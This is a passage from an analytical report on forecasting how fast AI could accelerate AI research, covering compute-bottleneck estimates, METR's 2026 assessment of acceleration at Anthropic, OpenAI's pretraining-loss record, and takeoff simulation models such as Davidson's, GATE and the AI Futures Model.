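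The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as computing power. It leaves out the computing needed to train new models and run experiments, though Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including computing for experiments as a research input would raise the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 and reduce efficiency returns to 0.8. The model also can't represent full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as higher efficiency on one task.

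### Computing power for experiments

A company with a hundred times as much research labour could plan each experiment more carefully, but it couldn't run a hundred times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for limited computing power. They use a CES function whose two inputs are research labour and research compute.

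A low elasticity would limit acceleration more in Whitfill and Wu's model than in Tadepalli's, where better AI steadily reduces the share of tasks that need people. In Whitfill and Wu's model nothing reduces the need for computing power, so with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, research output cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, in which case a team of constant size could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

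Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use 2% more computing per researcher. They gathered data on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

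Their two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When the input is the amount of computing, σ is estimated at 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for computing. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold increase in labour on fixed chips would raise research output about 35-fold. When the input is instead the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, σ is estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero the extra labour would not raise output at all.

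The answers differ because training runs grew quickly. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more units that its cost rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing. If research depends on raw computing power, they were shifting their spending towards something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it replaces labour easily. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

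We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took up 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates are unaffected. If it changed over the years, the near-frontier result could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that companies always had enough computing for the same number of near-frontier experiments.

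The more optimistic result depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but close enough that the true value could lie on either side.

Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, because a fixed advantage isn't enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but others may reveal little about frontier models.

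A company could test this directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest a low elasticity.

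### Growth spurts and the apple-picking model

Amdahl's law, with computing power in place of time, also accounts for the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues predict. If training has two necessary stages, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each stage:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two stages start with equal amounts of computing, and AI doubles the efficiency of the second stage every three months but can't improve the first. Overall efficiency rises by a third in the first three months. The gain over the year is 1.9-fold, though extrapolating from the first three months would predict 3.2-fold, and it can never exceed twofold. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second stage equals that stage's share of the computing, which falls from 50% to 6% over the year.

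Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply a similar idea to the search for improvements. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then:

share of apples left = h × e^−(human effort + agent effort) + (1−h) × e^−(human effort)

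Effort here means the amount spent multiplied by how quickly searchers find apples per unit of money. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.72. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as quickly as people for the same money.

| Budget | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone | Found by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit | 39% | 55% | 57% |
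| One unit | 63% | 60% | 74% |
| Two units | 86% | 60% | 90% |

Agents yield more than people on a small budget, but people overtake them as the budget grows. The best mix is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents, which pick most of the low apples, and the rest on people.

In this model, a new generation of agents therefore produces a one-time jump, after which human research continues at the same proportional rate as before, whereas in the standard models better AI makes research permanently faster. This difference matters when measuring AI's contribution. An agent might match a week of a skilled person's work on an algorithm, but running it again wouldn't add another week, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. Frequent releases of better agents could make a series of such jumps look like smooth progress.

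Progress can still sustain itself if agents work on AI research and each generation's discoveries extend the reach of the next. For this to happen, a small rise in reach must make enough new improvements accessible to raise the next generation's reach by more than that amount. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling must produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence that agents mostly find the easier improvements comes from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By early 2026, participants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, while the AI-assisted contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examined each saved about 1%. Their model of research is deliberately simple. It leaves out the help that agents give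 to human researchers, and it assumes that progress depends only on thinking and is never limited by a shortage of computing for experiments.

The range of research that agents can do may also be growing quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

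## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research now

Every model of the feedback loop needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden took theirs mainly from interviews, surveys and earlier forecasts, but by late 2026 researchers had more direct measurements. The table lists five kinds of evidence, starting with the least informative about the pace of progress.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
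|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times as many per engineer at Anthropic in mid-2026 as before 2025 | Coding is only part of research, and more code may not be better code |
| Self-reported uplift | 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers; 4 and later 12 times among Anthropic staff | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Controlled trials | Lower productivity with AI tools from early 2025 | The tools are out of date |
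| Trend in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade |
| Overall pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | The estimate rests partly on judgement and on secret data |

A controlled trial gives the best evidence about causes because it compares similar work with and without AI. The last two measurements show how fast AI is improving, but not why.

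### Code, surveys and trials

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's total output, provided that each line is as useful and concise as before. For illustration, if research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to code, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. An elasticity of one third gives exactly twice as much. The gain is smaller if AI writes wordier code, or code that nobody would otherwise have needed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

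Surveys cover all of a person's work, but they require people to imagine how much they would have done without AI. In a survey of technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median reported speedup was threefold, which METR expected to overstate the gain in value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

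Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In April 2026, the company published a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

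By October 2026, staff reported that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated it as very loose evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet automating research and so posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating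 it.

In the main controlled trial, METR tested how AI tools from early 2025 affected experienced open-source developers and found that the tools made them less productive, as Cunningham and colleagues report. The trial is too old to tell us much about the agents of late 2026, but it gives a reason to distrust surveys, because METR's later survey respondents remembered a 1.3-fold gain from the same period. The two groups were different, and some people may have benefited while others didn't, but a remembered gain of 30% is clearly compatible with no actual gain.

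### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Even an accurate survey would overstate how much progress has sped up. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from training on more chips, which faster researchers don't directly provide.

Suppose that software progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research labour. Suppose also that half of AI progress comes from software and half from growth in training compute, which continues at its old rate. The pace of progress is then:

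pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × (labour uplift)^0.5

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling in the pace of AI progress and estimates the labour uplift it would require. Software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times and squares it to get a labour uplift of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests it might need to be about tenfold after several months.

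That is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a twelvefold uplift would multiply the pace by only about 1.6. Cotra also stresses that a tenfold uplift means each researcher can think, read, talk and do everything else ten times as fast, which helps more than having ten people for every researcher.

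### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

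METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team supported the estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of AI capability. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the acceleration could be much smaller than 1.9.

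Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that the benchmarks understate how good its models are.

The estimate depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, because a model can start helping with research months before its public release. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's scores.

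#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

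AI was mostly helping people at this stage. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for a takeoff forecast, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the public version.

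Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

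The redactions make METR's estimate harder to use, but a forecaster can still treat it as the judgement of people who saw much more than the public, with a range of 1.3 to 3. They can give less weight to the 1.9 from the public benchmark data. Anthropic's own view was similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

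The difference between "nearly two" and "two" matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as especially important if AI has plausibly caused it. Cotra thinks the company has already passed that point. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

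#### Other readings of the benchmark trend

A trend can also look steeper because the earlier period was slow. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a return to normal progress would account for part of the increase. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already answer most questions correctly, so further improvement is hard to measure.

Anthropic may instead have made a single large gain when it introduced its Mythos models. Scores kept rising quickly with the newer internal models, which is evidence against a jump with no lasting acceleration. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the points well. Over one year, the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 is only about three months of progress at the old rate. Which explanation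 is right matters more for identifying the cause, because a jump could have come from training a larger model.

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, so the exponential growth rate roughly doubled. The article links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies had spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could increase their spending very quickly, and the article predicted that progress would slow once it took up a sizeable share of computing. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline includes most of this earlier speed-up. Some of the recent acceleration could still come from a new method that people found.

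### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. For that, each improvement has to add enough research effort to make up for the growing difficulty of the next one. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI was to that condition:

returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

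The first factor is a ratio of growth rates, much like Forethought's r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio equals 1. They set the last factor to 6.5, based on the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. So each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, if better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute.

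The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort. At that threshold, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency also double research effort, which is just enough to keep the growth rate constant when returns to research are 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if upgrading from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

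To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, based on the Anthropic survey. This implies a gain of about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only about 48% to research effort, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

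#### Why a doubled pace is compatible with a weak loop

METR estimates the current speed of progress, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate what would happen to that speed if outside inputs such as staff and chips stopped growing. A company can make progress twice as fast as before because AI has made its researchers more productive, and still slow down if it stops hiring and buying computing power.

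Suppose software progress is running at twice its old rate when those outside inputs freeze. If the rate of improvement is proportional to research effort, and returns to research are 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort rises. The loop adds 48% to effort with each doubling, so the growth rate falls to 74% of its previous value each time. Software progress is about 1.5 times its old rate after one doubling, 1.1 times after two, and 0.8 times after three. If a point added more than 15% to research effort, the rate would rise after each doubling instead.

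In practice, AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so a company could maintain or increase its pace of research for years even with a weak feedback loop. A forecaster who looked only at the pace could mistake this for self-sustaining acceleration. They could also miss self-sustaining acceleration, because the loop could cross the threshold for it while the pace was still only modestly above its old level.

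#### How firm the calibration is

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. At the threshold, research effort doubles with every 4.5 points, so a 16-point gain would require about a 12-fold uplift. The Slack polls gave the same number in October, but for a newer model, which had probably gained more than 16 points and so would need a higher uplift.

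The comparison also treats labour uplift as a rise in total research effort. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%.

A different estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse the conclusion. The calculation uses a threefold gain each year, from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the 4% would not. But if companies are increasing research effort more than threefold a year by running many more AI agents,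 returns to research are lower and the threshold rises.

The calibration therefore mainly helps identify which numbers matter. It is weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and it doesn't show that the loop will stay there. METR's assessment led some forecasters to expect a faster takeoff, but it doesn't measure the missing number, which is how much extra research effort each new model provides.

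### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't hit a ceiling when a model gets most answers right. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of this loss and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards.

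*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold speedup is in pretraining loss, and OpenAI's overall progress didn't necessarily speed up as much. Pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which was responsible for much of the progress in the earlier period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart,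 although the later model was far more capable. The sevenfold figure is so large partly because pretraining progress had nearly stalled beforehand.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the faster improvement without relying on AI speeding up research, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary human research could then have gone into new models at once, along with computing power that the company had been unable to use well. The steeper fall in loss began around the time of a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the fast improvement should fade once the backlog is used up. This explanation fits the timing well and seems a better starting point than crediting AI with most of the change, though AI may have helped fix the pretraining problem.

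The measurement itself may be misleading. OpenAI's test sample was small, and the company changed how its models divide text into units, which can alter the score if uncorrected. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI shows no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a model could predict text much better without a matching gain on tasks that require extended work.

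For forecasting, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from AI, larger training runs or the backlog. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Comparable records of both companies' training compute would help separate the causes.

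### Data that laboratories would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that AI companies could feasibly make and share. The table gives the most important ones and the internal scores that METR used at Anthropic.

| Data | What a forecaster could learn |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Yearly research spending on people, data, experiments and AI agents | How fast research effort is growing, and therefore the returns to research |
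| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How much of the growth in staff adds to research |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes directly |
| Results of randomised trials with more and less capable models | How much research effort an extra ECI point adds |
| Performance of AI agents on real training problems | Whether success on benchmarks carries over to research |
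| Efficiency gains measured on small and large models | Whether better algorithms help without more chips |
| Scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them | Whether the pace is changing before the public can see it |

The randomised trials would be the most useful for determining whether the loop sustains itself. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research they complete. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per ECI point is rising towards 15%. The main difficulty is measuring completed research, because counting experiments or lines of code would have the same problems as the simplest measurements.

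Spending on AI agents would be easier to report, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for it. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026. Because OpenAI did not give the starting share, it could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly change total research effort, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it greatly.

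## Choosing a simulation model and checking its record

A forecast starts from measurements of the current pace. To get from there to a date, a forecaster has to work out how software, chips, money and research effort change together over the following years. Simulation models calculate this step by step. Three of them cover most or all of a takeoff: Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025), and the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised since. They leave out different frictions, so a forecaster should know what is missing before adding anything.

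### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson wrote the report behind the model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

All three refer to the largest training run so far. If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar, and a developer spends three times as much, effective compute rises twelvefold.

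The model ties effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform all of them would take 10^36 computing operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI that can perform 20% of them would take one ten-thousandth as many. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross that gap. Evidence for the size of the gap is limited. A comparison of brain size and intelligence suggests about a hundredfold, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests closer to a hundred thousandfold. Davidson considers anything from tenfold to a hundred millionfold plausible.

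At each step, the simulation calculates effective compute and looks up how many tasks AI can automate. It then uses a CES function, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, to calculate how much this automation raises research output. Automating half of the tasks raises output between twofold and eightfold, depending on the amount of AI labour. A shortage of compute for experiments can reduce the gain further. The extra research improves software and chips, while automation elsewhere raises GDP, which funds larger training runs. The next step therefore begins with more effective compute.

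Investment follows a schedule that Davidson chose. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. The people and equipment devoted to chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a cap.

With human investment alone, the model gives a takeoff of about 12 years on Davidson's best-guess values. AI's contribution to research and GDP shortens that to about five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn values, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

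#### Delays that Davidson left out

The model includes a delay between designing better chips and manufacturing them. It has no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work, and none in moving people to other tasks once AI has taken over theirs. Davidson acknowledges both omissions. If people move slowly, fewer of them are improving AI than the model assumes, and AGI arrives later. Davidson thinks this matters most if AI takes over entire jobs, because people who lose only some of their tasks can carry on with the rest.

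Davidson's model leaves out deployment delay, but Davidson argues that this delay should affect AI research less than the wider economy. AI research and chip production don't deal directly with customers, so they face fewer regulations and less resistance from people who distrust AI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, while its use would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%, assuming the AI shares human goals.

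That is a good argument about installing AI, but it doesn't apply to reallocating people. A laboratory can give its staff a new coding agent overnight, but turning programmers who no longer need to program into good judges of experiments could take much longer, for reasons unrelated to customers or regulators.

Davidson corrected for the missing delays by hand. The median barely changed, from 2.9 to 3 years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20 years. The 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years because Davidson also allowed for sudden jumps in capability. So friction mainly lengthened the slow end of this forecast. The correction covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not an unusually large effort to slow down for safety.

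#### Dates that now look too late

The median simulation had AI able to automate all cognitive tasks by 2043. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with updated figures gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson had deliberately chosen a cautious assumption, that the efficiency of training algorithms would double every two and a half years, or grow 1.3-fold a year. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. This error came from the starting data, so it is not evidence about friction. Nobody can check the predicted length of takeoff until AI can do all cognitive tasks.

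### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is built for economic questions. It starts from computing and algorithms, and calculates how much of the economy AI can automate and the resulting investment, innovation and growth. Like Davidson's model, it estimates the computing needed for AGI from comparisons with the human brain, and it assumes AI takes over research task by task. With its median settings, GATE projects AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

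*GATE* differs from Davidson's model mainly in making investment endogenous, meaning that it responds to the rest of the model. Davidson set in advance when spending would speed up and by how much. In GATE, if automation raises output less than expected, there is less reason to invest in chips, and the next round of AI progress slows. GATE therefore suits modelling the long loop from revenue to more computing, and a friction placed anywhere in the economy can affect AI capability as well as growth.

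The paper's abstract names one friction on investment, adjustment costs, which make a rapid expansion more expensive than a gradual one. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of data centres, and adding more in any year costs, on top of its price, the square of the addition, divided by the existing stock. (This is a common textbook form and not necessarily the one in GATE.) Adding $100 billion in a single year costs $200 billion in total, while adding $25 billion a year for four years costs about $119 billion. The company would choose the faster route only if having the data centres early was worth the extra $81 billion.

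Adjustment costs have both technical and institutional causes. A builder in a hurry pays overtime, outbids rivals for electrical equipment and hires lawyers to deal with permits, and the model can represent all of this as one higher price. A higher price would not represent permit delays or refusals well. The model needs a fixed delay for a permit that takes two years whatever the applicant pays, and a probability that the authorities refuse one.

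The abstract of *GATE* mentions no labour frictions, such as time spent retraining or looking for a job. A model in which displaced workers are immediately productive elsewhere will overstate output during the transition, so anyone using *GATE* to forecast growth would benefit from checking how the version they run treats displaced workers. Epoch AI provides an interactive version in which users can change the parameters and try out policy interventions.

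GATE and Davidson's model both produce numbers for the period after AI has taken over all of AI research, but neither is a good guide to it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that neither model's developers claim that it handles this period well.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows a single leading developer. Its inputs are METR's time horizons, projections of the developer's computing power and staff, and estimates of how research works, many of them intuitive guesses. Its main output is how much AI automates and speeds up AI software research at each date. Each forecaster in the group enters their own values, so the model has no single official result.

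**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates the time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. It slows the trend if growth in chips, investment or recruitment slows, and speeds it up as AI contributes more to research. It can also let the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, because an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

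**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding helps when computing power for experiments is scarce.

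Once AI does all the research, better research taste extracts more from each experiment, but further improvements become harder to find. To compare these effects, the model calculates how long AI's contribution to research speed takes to double if only taste improves. With the median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so if the first takes six months, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. In 17%, each takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the last, so a six-month doubling is followed by doublings of less than about 4.2 and 2.9 months. Computing power also keeps growing, so progress can still reach superintelligence when better taste alone would not sustain the acceleration.

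Davidson and Houlden's simulation of a software explosion asks a similar question, but measures progress mainly by how little compute AI needs to reach a given performance. The AI Futures Project thinks better research judgement, or taste, would drive an explosion more than copies that need less compute to run. That seems plausible when experiments are the scarce input, since a thousand extra AI researchers add little if they propose poor experiments and the stock of chips is fixed. But taste is harder to measure than efficiency, and much of the project's forecast has depended on its model's assumptions about taste.

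The model leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and the rest of the economy. It assumes that the supply of data improves in step with algorithms. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) notes that computing power in the November 2026 version follows a fixed projection and doesn't respond to AI's success. The developer therefore gets the same number of chips whether its revenue surges or it fails to win customers.

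To account for these gaps, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 in December 2025. The change was mostly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. But Lifland also raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because automated chip research and production might have time to help. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, considered the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

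### From AI 2027 to the longer forecast of December 2025

The group's earlier model, *Timelines Forecast*, accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It also extended METR's time horizon, but required AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding target than the Automated Coder. With its median values, the model put that arrival in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially.

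The December 2025 model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| A smaller effect from AI helping with research before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time horizon trend and similar quantities | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
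| Counting computing for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

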